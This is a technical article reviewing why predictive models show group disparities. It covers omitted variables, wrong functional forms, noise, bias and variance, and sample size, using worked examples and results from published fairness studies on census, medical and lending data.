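Fitting an intercept and a slope on x by least squares makes the errors average zero over everyone and leaves them uncorrelated with x. Each coefficient in a linear model adds one condition of this kind, and there are no others. A group's errors are therefore guaranteed to average zero only if group membership is a linear combination of the model's predictors.

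Let groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the population, with mean errors e_A and e_B. The first condition becomes p_A e_A + p_B e_B = 0, so the mean error gap, e_B − e_A, equals e_B / p_A. For a given gap, equal group sizes minimise the larger of the two errors, making each half the gap, although Fu and colleagues call this the worst case. If group B were a tenth of the population, its mean error would be nine-tenths of the gap.

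If a model's mean error in a group is not zero, the model could also be more accurate, provided the predictors reveal who belongs to the group. If the mean errors are +e and −e in two equal groups, subtracting e from the first group's predictions and adding it to the second's lowers the mean squared error by e². *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses a general version of this fact to prove that minimising the loss over large enough neural networks leaves only small errors for any group that a smaller network could pick out from the predictors.

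But e² is small when e is small, which is why the misfit in the income example barely affected overall accuracy.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove an upper limit on group errors in an accurate model. They measure these errors as the average distance between a person's score and the average outcome of people in the same group with the same score. For squared error, this distance is at most four times the square root of the model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best possible model that uses both the predictors and the group. An excess of only 0.0001 therefore still allows an average distance of up to 4 percentage points. The researchers also fitted logistic regressions to US census data from 1994. When they removed predictors or penalised large coefficients more heavily, both the loss and the group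 differences in outcomes at the same score increased.

### Correct models, wrong forms and missing variables

Fu and colleagues define the mean error gap as the protected group's average error minus the other group's. They begin with an outcome that depends linearly on two variables:

y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

The noise averages zero in both groups, so group membership has no effect of its own. With unlimited data, a regression on both variables recovers the true coefficients. The errors then contain only noise, so the gap is zero, even if X₁ and X₂ are strongly correlated with the group.

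If the developer leaves out X₂, the gap becomes

β₂ × { [Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)] × ΔX₁ − ΔX₂ }

where Δ is the protected group's mean minus the other group's. The first term in the braces is the difference in X₂ that the model infers from X₁, and the second is the actual difference. If X₂ matters, the gap disappears only when the two are equal.

The researchers then simulated two groups of 10,000 people. X₁ averages 1 in both groups, while X₂ averages 3 in the protected group and 1 in the other. The last column below is calculated from their stated settings, assuming unlimited data.

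| True relationship | Model | Predictors | Reported size of gap | Size implied by the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear regression | X₁ and X₂ | 0.002 | 0 |
| Linear | Linear regression | X₁ only | 2.02 | 2 |
| Linear | Random forest | X₁ and X₂ | 0.001 | 0 |
| Linear | Random forest | X₁ only | 0.98 | 2 |
| Polynomial | Linear regression | X₁ and X₂ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Polynomial | Linear regression | X₁ only | 2.02 | 9 |

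The table shows the size of each gap but not its sign, because the published signs are unreliable. In the second row, the model underestimates the protected group, so the gap should be −2, but the paper prints +2.02. The paper also describes a positive gap in creditworthiness scores as bias against the protected group, although by its own definition a positive gap means that the model overestimates that group's creditworthiness relative to the other's.

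The first two rows support the theory, but the random forest's gap of 0.98 does not show that flexibility helps when a variable is missing. X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so any fixed function of X₁ gives both groups the same average prediction and leaves a gap of 2. The lower figure probably comes from testing the forest on its training data, where it can partly reproduce the outcomes it was fitted to.

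The polynomial rows do not match the stated settings either. The 0.75 is poor evidence that fitting a line produces a gap when the true relationship is curved, although it certainly can.

For yes-or-no outcomes with X₂ missing, the paper reports gaps of 0.36 for logistic regression and 0.45 for the similar probit regression, although its stated settings imply about 0.42 for probit. The paper's proof for probit assumes that X₂ varies as much within each group as in the whole population. This is possible only if X₂ has the same mean in every group, and in that case there is no gap.

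### A straight line through a curve

A simpler example isolates the effect of a wrong functional form. Let y = x², where x is distributed symmetrically around 0 in two equally large groups, with variance 1 in group A and 4 in group B. Because x averages zero in each group, the average outcome equals the variance of x, so it is 1 in group A and 4 in group B.

The slope of the best line is Cov(x, x²) / Var(x). The covariance equals E[x³], which is zero for a distribution symmetric around zero, so the line is flat and predicts the overall average of 2.5 for everyone. It overestimates group A by 1.5 and underestimates group B by 1.5. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, works through a similar case in which x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the best line is flat at 1/3.

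A quadratic model fits the curve exactly. It removes both errors but raises the prediction gap from 0 to 3. An auditor who compared only average predictions would prefer the line, although its average prediction is wrong for both groups.

The direction of the error depends on where the groups lie on the curve. Suppose the variances stay the same, but x averages −2 in group A and +2 in group B. The average outcomes are now 5 and 8, and the slope of the best line is 9/6.5, or about 1.38. The line predicts a gap of about 5.5, when the actual gap is 3, so this time the quadratic model narrows the prediction gap.

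| Difference, group B minus group A | Both groups centred on 0 | Centred on −2 and +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap, straight line | 0 | 5.5 |
| Prediction gap, quadratic | 3 | 3 |
| Mean error gap, straight line | −3 | 2.5 |
| Mean error gap, quadratic | 0 | 0 |

For two equally large groups with symmetric distributions, the line's mean error gap is

D(2δ² − v) / (v + δ²)

where D is group B's variance minus group A's, v is the average of the two variances, and δ is half the distance between the means. If the variances are equal, the gap is zero however far apart the groups are. This explains most of the zero for Fu and colleagues' polynomial, since each of their variables has a variance of 1 in both groups. (The remaining term, X₁X₂, happens to add no gap either.)

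As with the income levels, whether a more flexible model narrows or widens the prediction gap depends on the sign of the misspecification gap it removes. Liu and colleagues prove a related result, that as a model approaches the best predictor that uses group membership, the differences in groups' average scores cannot fall much below the differences in their actual outcome rates.

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) finds that forcing average predictions to be equal adds error, and that in models of what students know, most of the added error comes from overestimating the students who are behind.

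Medical risk models provide a more realistic example of a wrong form. A patient who dies of one disease can no longer develop another, but some models treat such a death as if the patient had dropped out of the study. In simulations, *Competing Risks* (2025) finds that this can amplify disparities between groups that differ in their risk of the competing event. A standard correction, the Fine-Gray model, still left larger gaps than the theory predicted, possibly because it assumes risks are proportional. More flexible neural networks left gaps closer to the predicted size.

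### When the relationship itself differs between groups

The same predictor may matter more in one group than in another. Suppose a worker's output, y, equals their experience, x, in group A, while everyone in group B produces 1 regardless of experience. The groups are the same size, and x has variance 1 in each, with a mean of 0 in group A and 1 in group B.

| Model | Mean error gap (B minus A) | Mean squared error, A | Mean squared error, B | Overall |
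|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Separate intercepts, shared slope | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate intercepts and slopes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single line fitted to everyone has a slope of 0.6, which is too shallow for group A and too steep for group B. Giving each group its own intercept closes the gap in mean error between the groups and improves overall accuracy, but it makes predictions for group A worse because the shared slope falls to 0.5, further from group A's true slope of 1.

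*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives a similar example with three groups. Giving a classifier a separate intercept for each group, while keeping one shared slope, makes it more accurate for two groups and less accurate for the third, which needs a different slope.

In another of their examples, the model has group terms but lacks an interaction between them. A classifier must separate 50 positive cases (25 young men and 25 old women) from 51 negative ones (24 young women and 27 old men). Without age or sex, it does best by labeling everyone negative, which produces 50 errors. With one term for age and one for sex, it makes only 24 errors, but it now mislabels all 24 young women, who were classified correctly before. This happens because being young and being female each raise the score, and the model has no way to lower it for people who are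 both. Adding a term for young women would remove every error.

The researchers found the same pattern when they predicted sleep apnea using a dataset of 1,152 patients published in 2016. Adding terms for age and sex to a logistic regression reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but increased it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

The paper reports that such terms significantly worsened the error rate of at least one group in four of six clinical datasets, collected between the 1980s and 2015. These counts need caution because the paper states the hypotheses of its statistical test the wrong way round.

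Training a separate model for each group lets every slope differ between groups, but each model has less data. In one dataset, separate models increased the error by about 10 percentage points for HIV-positive patients over 30. In another, of 2,066 kidney patients admitted between 2001 and 2019, a logistic regression with terms for race and sex misclassified 55.5% of Black women. A model trained only on their records lowered that error by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers found that no method worked best everywhere, and they recommend comparing each group's results with those of a model without group terms.

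Groups can appear to have different slopes even when they follow the same rule. In the textbook's example, y = x², the best line has a slope of +1 if x lies between 0 and 1, and −1 if x lies between −1 and 0. Two groups in these ranges would seem to need opposite slopes, although one curve describes both. A flexible model could fit both without knowing anyone's group. That is impossible in the experience example, because workers with the same experience produce different amounts depending on their group.

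### Simple rules and equity

Some theorists have argued that simplicity itself is unfair to disadvantaged groups. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies rules that sort applicants into categories and give everyone in a category its average score. Dropping variables or using a short decision tree produces such a rule. In the paper's model, group membership has no effect on qualifications once the other features are known, but the advantaged group makes up a larger share of applicants at higher levels of qualification.

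They prove that any simple rule of this kind can be replaced by a more complex one that, for at least some admission rates, selects both better-qualified applicants and more applicants from the disadvantaged group. Neither measure gets worse at any other rate.

Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 50 advantaged and 50 disadvantaged. Only essays matter, and 30 of the advantaged applicants and 20 of the disadvantaged applicants write strong ones. The table gives expected numbers.

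| Admission rule | Strong applicants admitted | Disadvantaged applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 25 | 25 |
| Ignore essays and prefer the group with the better average | 30 | 0 |
| Read essays and admit the strongest | 50 | 20 |
| Admit strong disadvantaged applicants first, then draw lots | 31 | 31 |

The last rule does better than the first on both counts, as the theorem guarantees, but it does so by using group membership, which the law may forbid. The rule in the third row, which relies on accuracy alone, admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than drawing lots. The theorem therefore does not imply that a more flexible model trained only for accuracy will help the disadvantaged group.

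The second row illustrates another of their results, that a simple rule can create an incentive to discriminate. Once the college ignores essays, it can admit more strong applicants by favouring the advantaged group, even though knowing an applicant's group did not help when it read the essays.

These theorems do not cover straight-line models, which don't average people within categories. The theorems also measure equity by who gets in. The college that ignores essays overestimates disadvantaged applicants on average, because it assumes each has a 50% chance of a strong essay when the true figure is 40%.

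### What the No-Free-Fairness theorems add

Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that disparities can come from the task, limited data or a limited class of models, and offers a theorem for each. The theorems concern a model's loss, which can be the size of its errors or another penalty. Let a be the model's average loss over everyone, a_b its average loss in a group that makes up a share p_b of the population, and ε the average loss in the rest of the population divided by a_b. If ε is 1, the group and the rest of the population have the same average loss.

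The theorem on limited models starts from a_b*, the lowest cost that any model in the class can achieve for the group. If this is above zero, every model in the class satisfies

a ≥ ε · a_b* if ε ≤ 1

a ≥ ε · a_b* · (1 − p_b) if ε > 1

So if no available model predicts well for a group, equal costs require a high cost for everyone.

The proof is only arithmetic. The overall loss is a weighted average, a = a_b [p_b + (1 − p_b)ε], and a_b cannot be lower than a_b*. Substituting a_b* for a_b gives a stronger bound than the published one. The published bound becomes uninformative as ε approaches zero, where the disparity is greatest.

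The y = x² example shows how loose the published bound can be. Suppose x is normally distributed around 0 in both groups and the model class consists of straight lines. *Models as Approximations I* (2014), by Buja and colleagues, points out that a line approximates a curve better over a narrow range. A line's lowest possible mean squared error is 2 in the group where x has variance 1 and 32 in the group where it has variance 4. The line fitted to both groups has errors of 4.25 and 34.25, so ε is 0.12. The theorem then guarantees an overall error of at least 4.0, but the actual error is 19.25. The theorem also gives no information about the groups' mean errors of +1.5 and −1.5, because it does not account for whether predictions are too high or too low.

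The theorem also does not isolate misspecification. When outcomes are partly random, the minimum cost a_b* is above zero even for a perfectly flexible model, so it combines what Chen and colleagues separate as noise and bias. Than's theorem on the task has the same formula, but its minimum cost is that of the best of all possible rules instead of the best in a limited class. The difference between the two minimums would measure how the model's form affects the group, but neither theorem provides an estimate of it.

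The theorem on limited data applies to yes-or-no problems that some rule could solve perfectly. For any learning method and sample size, the expected cost ratio is at least 1/4 on some of these problems. (The ratio's denominator is kept at or above a chosen floor, c.) This bound does not show that disparity is unavoidable, because a ratio of 1, which means equal costs, also satisfies it.

Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the lower bound it relies on does not show this. The bound puts the worst-case overall cost at c(1 − p_b)/4 or more. The cost does not depend on c, so the bound must hold for every permitted c, including the largest, 1. The worst-case cost is then at least (1 − p_b)/4 at every sample size, whether or not anyone enforces fairness. This is a version of the familiar result that no method can learn every possible problem from limited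 data.

### Does a missing variable count as misspecification?

Researchers disagree about whether a model is misspecified when it merely lacks a relevant variable. Fu and colleagues say it is, as do d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta in *Conscientious Classification* (2019). By contrast, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression well specified if its best-fitting coefficients would be the same for any distribution of the predictors. This depends only on how the outcome relates to the predictors in the model, so by this definition a missing variable is not in itself a misspecification.

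In Fu and colleagues' simulation, half the people at each value of X₁ belong to each group, and the average of X₂ at that value is 2. Since y = −2 + X₁ + X₂ plus noise, the average outcome among people with a given X₁ is exactly X₁. The regression on X₁ alone is therefore already the best possible predictor from that variable. Its misspecification gap is zero, but its mean error gap has a magnitude of 2, and changing the form of the regression could not reduce the mean error gap.

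In other cases, the two problems overlap. The line fitted to y = x² could be described as lacking the variable x², but anyone who knows x can calculate x². In general, a more flexible model can recover the part of a missing variable that the available predictors can predict, but only new data can supply the rest. Likewise, no functional form can restore the exact value of a predictor measured with noise.

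Liu and colleagues make a similar separation when they divide a model's excess squared error into three terms:

- error from having a finite sample;
- error from the limits of the model class;
- error from not knowing people's group, when the group affects outcomes among people with the same predictors.

A more flexible model class reduces only the second term and may increase the first. Missing variables other than the group do not appear in any term, because the benchmark lacks them too.

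*Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) gives a medical example of the third term. Some groups are already sicker when they first see a doctor. The paper proves that a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate how ill their members are, even when it makes the best possible use of their symptoms. Adding information about the group would help, but better curve-fitting would not.

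There is still a case for the broader definition. Developers often choose to leave a variable out, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems treat dropping variables and using short decision trees as the same kind of simplification. Knowing which kind of error was responsible also doesn't help an applicant whom the model underestimates. d'Alessandro and colleagues argue that functional form is rarely a concern now that random forests and neural networks can approximate almost any relationship given enough data, and they put more weight on the choice of inputs, target and loss function. They warn, for example, that women may appear to default more often than men only because a model lacks data on income.

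The two definitions lead to different remedies. If a flexible model fitted to plenty of data and tested on new cases still has the same mean error gap as a simple one, the likely cause is missing information, so the developer should look for better predictors.

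## Experiments on public datasets: noise, model fit and sample size

Chen and colleagues proposed splitting differences in error size into noise, bias and variance, which is useful because each part has its own remedy. They tried the method on census, hospital and book-review data.

### Dividing a difference in error

For squared error, the division compares three predictions for the same person. One is the best possible prediction given the predictors and the group. Another is the model's main prediction, meaning the average of what it would predict after training on many different samples of the same size. The last is the prediction it makes after training on one particular sample. Then:

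- noise is the average squared distance between the outcome and the best possible prediction;
- bias is the squared distance between the best possible prediction and the main prediction;
- variance is the average squared distance between the main prediction and the predictions from individual samples.

A group's mean squared error is the sum of its average noise, bias and variance, so

error gap = noise gap + bias gap + variance gap

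In the lending example, where the bank has unlimited data and fits a straight line, noise accounts for nearly everything:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1250 | 0.1600 | 0.0350 |
| Bias | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | −0.0007 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.1258 | 0.1601 | 0.0343 |

Bias in this sense differs from the misspecification gap because squaring removes the sign of the errors. The line's average errors for the two groups are equal in size, at −0.9 and +0.9 points, but its bias is ten times larger in group A, where its predictions are too high for half the borrowers and too low for the other half.

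If bias differs between groups, the model is not flexible enough to fit both. Than notes that such a disparity can persist even with abundant, balanced and noise-free data.

If variance differs between groups, the model depends too much on which records are in the sample. This usually means that one group has few members or widely spread predictors, and more records would help. If noise differs, the developer would need to measure something new, because the unexplained variation comes from information that neither more records nor a better curve would supply.

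Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. That predictor has no bias or variance, so its error gap equals the noise gap, and closing the gap without new information means adding error. In the lending example, the bank would have to raise group A's mean squared error by 0.035, which is equivalent to misestimating each of those borrowers' true risk by about 19 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving up accuracy to equalize errors makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure further variables.

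Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but separating noise from bias is much harder. Comparing two models helps, because the noise is the same for both, so any change in the error gap must come from bias or variance. This is exact only for squared error. With yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights that depend on the model. Variance can also lower the error rate, because a model that usually gets a case wrong may get it right when trained on a different sample.

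Another approach is to train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records. Variance vanishes as n grows, so δ is the sum of noise and bias. The curve can therefore show how much of a gap more data would remove, but not whether the rest comes from the model's form or from missing variables.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

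The income experiment used Adult, a dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women. It missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. Logistic regression and single decision trees gave similar results, which suggests that the form of the model was not the main cause.

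Sample size explained part of the gap in false negative rates, which shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied that with unlimited data this gap would fall to about 0.04, from 0.06 in the full dataset, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 0.08.

The evidence on noise is weaker. A method based on each person's nearest neighbours gave a lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, so men's incomes seemed harder to predict. But a method based on a statistical distance between high and low earners gave upper bounds of 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women, which contradict the first method's lower bounds.

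The researchers also looked for subgroups in which the gap was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs could reduce the gap.

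The hospital experiment used logistic regression to predict deaths among 25,879 adult intensive-care patients in Boston, with data from 2001 to 2012. The model used the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the lowest error rate, so group size alone cannot explain these differences.

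Differences were larger among patients whose notes concerned cancer, with error rates ranging from 12.3% for Hispanic patients to 30.2% for patients recorded as "Other". Adding training data did not reliably reduce these error rates, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories. That may be right, but a model that is too simple would also stop improving with more data, and a logistic regression on word counts is a simple model. The dataset also contains only 832 Hispanic patients, few of whom had cancer.

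The book-review experiment was the clearest case of variance. It used 13,244 Goodreads reviews collected in October 2017, of which 18% were of books by women, and predicted each reviewer's rating from the text. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The researchers then kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and gradually added reviews of books by women until the numbers were equal. The error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men.

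The fitted curves for this dataset are less convincing. They imply that with unlimited reviews the squared error would fall to about 0.001 for both sexes, so word counts would predict ratings almost perfectly. The researchers' test on artificial data, where they knew the true noise, showed how hard it is to estimate noise by extending such curves.

### The price of flexibility

A more flexible model has less bias but usually more variance, because it fits each part of the data more separately. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans across ten income levels. The majority group has 1,100 loans at each of nine levels, and a minority group has 100 loans at the tenth. At every level, the true risk is near 20% and a straight line misses it by 2 percentage points, too high at some levels and too low at others.

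If the bank instead estimates each level's risk from the loans at that level, the typical error is √(0.16/1,100), or 1.2 points, for the majority and √(0.16/100), or 4 points, for the minority. Average error falls, so a bank that compares models on that measure would switch, even though the minority's typical error would double. The minority would need 400 loans to match its accuracy under the line. The flexible estimates are correct on average over all the samples the bank might have drawn, but estimates from any one sample typically miss by the amounts above.

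Separate models for each group have the same drawback. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, they increased the error rates of both groups.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, find that the variance in a model that compromises between two groups rises with the noise in their outcomes and falls with the size of their samples. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) analyses a model trained on a mixture of two groups. In that setting, each group's variance depends on the noise in both groups.

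The length of training can also affect disparities in accuracy. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and made one group of images rare. Accuracy on the rare group lagged at first and then caught up. One network needed 291% extra training to close the gap when the rare group was 1% of the images, and 114% when it was 30%. Greater capacity reduced the delay but did not remove it. A developer who stops training once overall accuracy levels off may therefore deploy a flexible model that has not yet fitted the minority.

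### Removing a group from the training data

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. They then measured the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that the model correctly identifies. The table shows averages over ten runs of logistic regression or, for the two image datasets, neural networks.

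| Dataset and groups | None removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (1994), by sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult income (1994), by marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS reoffending (2013–14), by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Communities and Crime (1990–95), by race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Employment in a US census survey, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German Credit (1970s), by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
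| Chest X-rays (1992–2015), by sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skin conditions (published 2021), by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing four-fifths of a group's data should make the variance of anything the model learns from that group alone about five times larger. The gaps barely changed, so variance cannot have been a large part of them. The models were evidently learning relationships that held in both groups, and the advantaged group had enough data to estimate them.

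This measure is not very sensitive to variance, because random errors push predictions up as often as down and partly cancel in an average over ten runs. The gap in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, is more sensitive, but it also changed little in most of the tabular datasets when 80% of the group was missing. In the two image datasets it shifted by 2 and 5 points, both statistically significant changes.

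Removing a group completely from the training data forces the model to extrapolate to people unlike any it has seen. This affected random forests more than logistic regression. In the Adult data, the forest's gap by sex rose from 0.10 to 0.30, while its gap by marital status fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The marital status gap fell because a forest trained only on married people had no data showing that unmarried people earn less, so it identified more of the unmarried high earners.

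These results fit with those of Chen and colleagues, because the amount of data matters relative to what the model has to learn. Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the Adult data, but that left around 2,000 women and all the men, with only about a hundred predictors. Chen and colleagues saw large gains when they started from 1,000 people in total, or when they had 5,000 word counts and fewer than 2,000 reviews of women's books.

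Wrong labels widened the gap much more than people missing from the training data did. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they relabelled all of them, it rose to 0.55. The other predictors in that dataset identify sex very well, so the model could apply the false pattern to women alone.

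In the COMPAS data, where the predictors identify race poorly, relabelling every Black non-reoffender as a reoffender barely changed the gap, but only because the model became much worse at identifying non-reoffenders in both groups. The share it identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants.

The researchers warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing, where a small sample limits what anyone can learn about a model's errors. They also found that when 20% of labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

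### Flexible models of the wrong quantity

A flexible model does not help if it estimates the wrong quantity. The medical models in *Competing Risks* treat people who die of another cause as having left the study, so they estimate how many people would develop a disease if nothing else could kill them first. The paper proves that the relative overestimate equals the probability that another event comes first, among people who would otherwise have developed the disease by a given time.

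Suppose a model gives a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old the same 20% risk of heart disease. If death from another cause would come first in 10% of heart disease cases at 45 and 40% at 75, the true risks are 18% and 12%. A more flexible model of the same kind would still converge on 20% for both.

The researchers checked this on 25 simulated datasets of 30,000 people each. They compared the Fine-Gray model with three neural networks, fitting each model once with the competing event and once without it. Ignoring the event inflated all four models' risk estimates, roughly as the theory predicts.

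The networks matched the theoretical gap between groups more closely than the Fine-Gray model did, most clearly at the median event time, where they missed it by 0.09 to 0.17 on average and Fine-Gray missed it by 0.19. The ranking was less clear at the end of the period, when one network missed by 0.02, Fine-Gray by 0.08 and another network by 0.12. Only modelling the competing event removed the cause of the gap.

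The evidence from real patients is more limited. It comes from the records of 4,434 people in the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948. Of those aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of other causes before developing cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger participants. Accounting for these deaths in the most accurate network narrowed the gap in squared error between the age groups by 0.017 at one year, but by only 0.002 at five years and 0.001 at ten, no more than the variation between test samples. One would expect the effect to grow over time, since deaths from other causes accumulate.

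### Similar accuracy, different disparities

If many models predict about equally well, a developer's choice among them can affect a disparity. This matters in American law because a firm may be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its business equally well.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) measured how much disparities vary when a developer retrains a model. They used the 1994 Adult data, 2018 employment data from Alabama and 2017 mortgage applications from New York. For each dataset, they trained logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models of each type on random parts of every sample. They trained about 4 million models in total, including versions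 with fairness constraints.

Within a single dataset and model type, the difference in selection rates between white and non-white people often spanned about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually spanned less than 5. These models differed only in the records they were trained on and in other random aspects of training, so the spread is a form of variance.

A range over so many models overstates the variation a developer would normally see. If the disparities follow a roughly normal distribution, a range of 20 points among 225,000 models corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points. After about 60 models, each further retraining could be expected to reduce the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point.

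Searching directly for a less disparate model can reduce disparity more than retraining and relying on chance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose error was within 2% of the best possible, and found that a direct search produced much smaller disparities than random choice at the same accuracy. In one case, picking the least disparate of 40 randomly chosen models cut the disparity by 46%. Random choice did little in a health dataset, though it worked better there when limited to linear models.

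In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) varied the type of model, its settings and its predictors. For each of three datasets (Adult, German Credit and Boston-area mortgage applications), they kept between 250 and 464 models, all within 10% of the best accuracy they found. Some of the most accurate models came from methods designed to reduce disparities, which an ordinary search for accuracy would not have included.

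These searches show that equally accurate models trained on the same data can differ in disparity. The least disparate model does not necessarily describe people more truthfully. Hays and colleagues and Gillis, Stacy and colleagues compared accuracy and selection rates, and a model can narrow the gap in selection rates by overestimating one group and underestimating another.

### Linear, tree-based and pretrained models

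Since 2025, researchers have also tested pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on very large numbers of mostly artificial datasets. These models use labelled examples from a new table to make predictions about it without further training. They are among the most accurate methods for tabular data, so they are a good test of whether better prediction reduces disparities.

*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compared one such model, TabPFN, with older methods. The table below gives some of the results for 5,000 bank customers and 303 heart patients. The gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

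| Data and groups | Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, by education | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| | Random forest | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| | TabPFN | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Heart, by age | Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| | TabPFN | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Heart, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
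| | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| | TabPFN | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The flexible models had smaller gaps in error rates in every case. With these models, the gap in predictions stayed the same between education groups, widened between age groups and narrowed between the sexes. This fits the theory, in which a better model can widen or narrow the prediction gap.

The figures for heart patients are uncertain. A version of TabPFN further trained on each dataset reached 99% accuracy, which is remarkably high for 303 patients, so the models may have been trained on some of the test cases. That would make the gaps in error rates look smaller than they are.

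Liu, Khalil and Goel also removed people selectively, which had more effect than the random removal that Ceccon and colleagues tried. From a training set of 500 people in the Adult data, they removed 70% of a subgroup of women who worked long hours. The gap in positive predictions, averaged over race and sex, widened for every model, from 0.13 to 0.21 for logistic regression and from 0.16 to 0.23 for TabPFN. It did not widen consistently in the other datasets.

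*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison and found that more flexible models did not generally have smaller disparities. It used 2018 census data from eight US states to create 120 tasks, such as predicting income, employment or health coverage. On average, two recent pretrained models were the most accurate and also among the most unequal. Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees were generally less accurate and about as unequal. These results are averages, so flexible models may still have narrowed the gaps on some tasks and widened them on others.

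The researchers then trained their own model to suppress information about the protected attribute. It reduced the disparities by 32% to 75% relative to the strongest ordinary pretrained model and lost 2% to 11% in accuracy.

### What small public datasets cannot establish

Many of these measurements are based on very few people. German Credit contains 1,000 applicants, so the tests by Ceccon and colleagues used about 100 at a time. Roughly 19 of those were aged 25 or under, of whom about 11 were good credit risks. Changing the prediction for one of those 11 would change the young group's true positive rate by about 9 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect of removing young applicants.

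The studies are also not fully independent, because Chen, Ceccon, Hays, Gillis, Liu and their respective colleagues all used the Adult data. A peculiarity of the 1994 census or of the $50,000 income threshold could affect all of their results.

The datasets also don't record whether borrowers defaulted, the outcome that matters most to a lender. Adult records income, and the mortgage data used in these searches record whether the lender approved or made the loan. A model trained on the mortgage data therefore learns to predict lenders' decisions, and its errors cannot show whether it overestimates anyone's risk of default. They also cannot distinguish applicants who were riskier from applicants whose credit scores measured their risk poorly.

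Sample size limits what a comparison of models can show about the causes of disparities. Measuring the misspecification gap requires a good approximation of the best possible predictor, and a few thousand records are rarely enough to produce one. A flexible model fitted to so little data adds variance, so when its gap differs from a linear model's, the difference reflects both a better functional form and sampling noise.

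Hays and colleagues note that commercial lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with detailed credit histories and up to thousands of predictors. They expect retrained models to vary less from one another when samples are larger, and they describe their own results as illustrative, not representative of industry.

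## The US mortgage study: flexibility or triangulation

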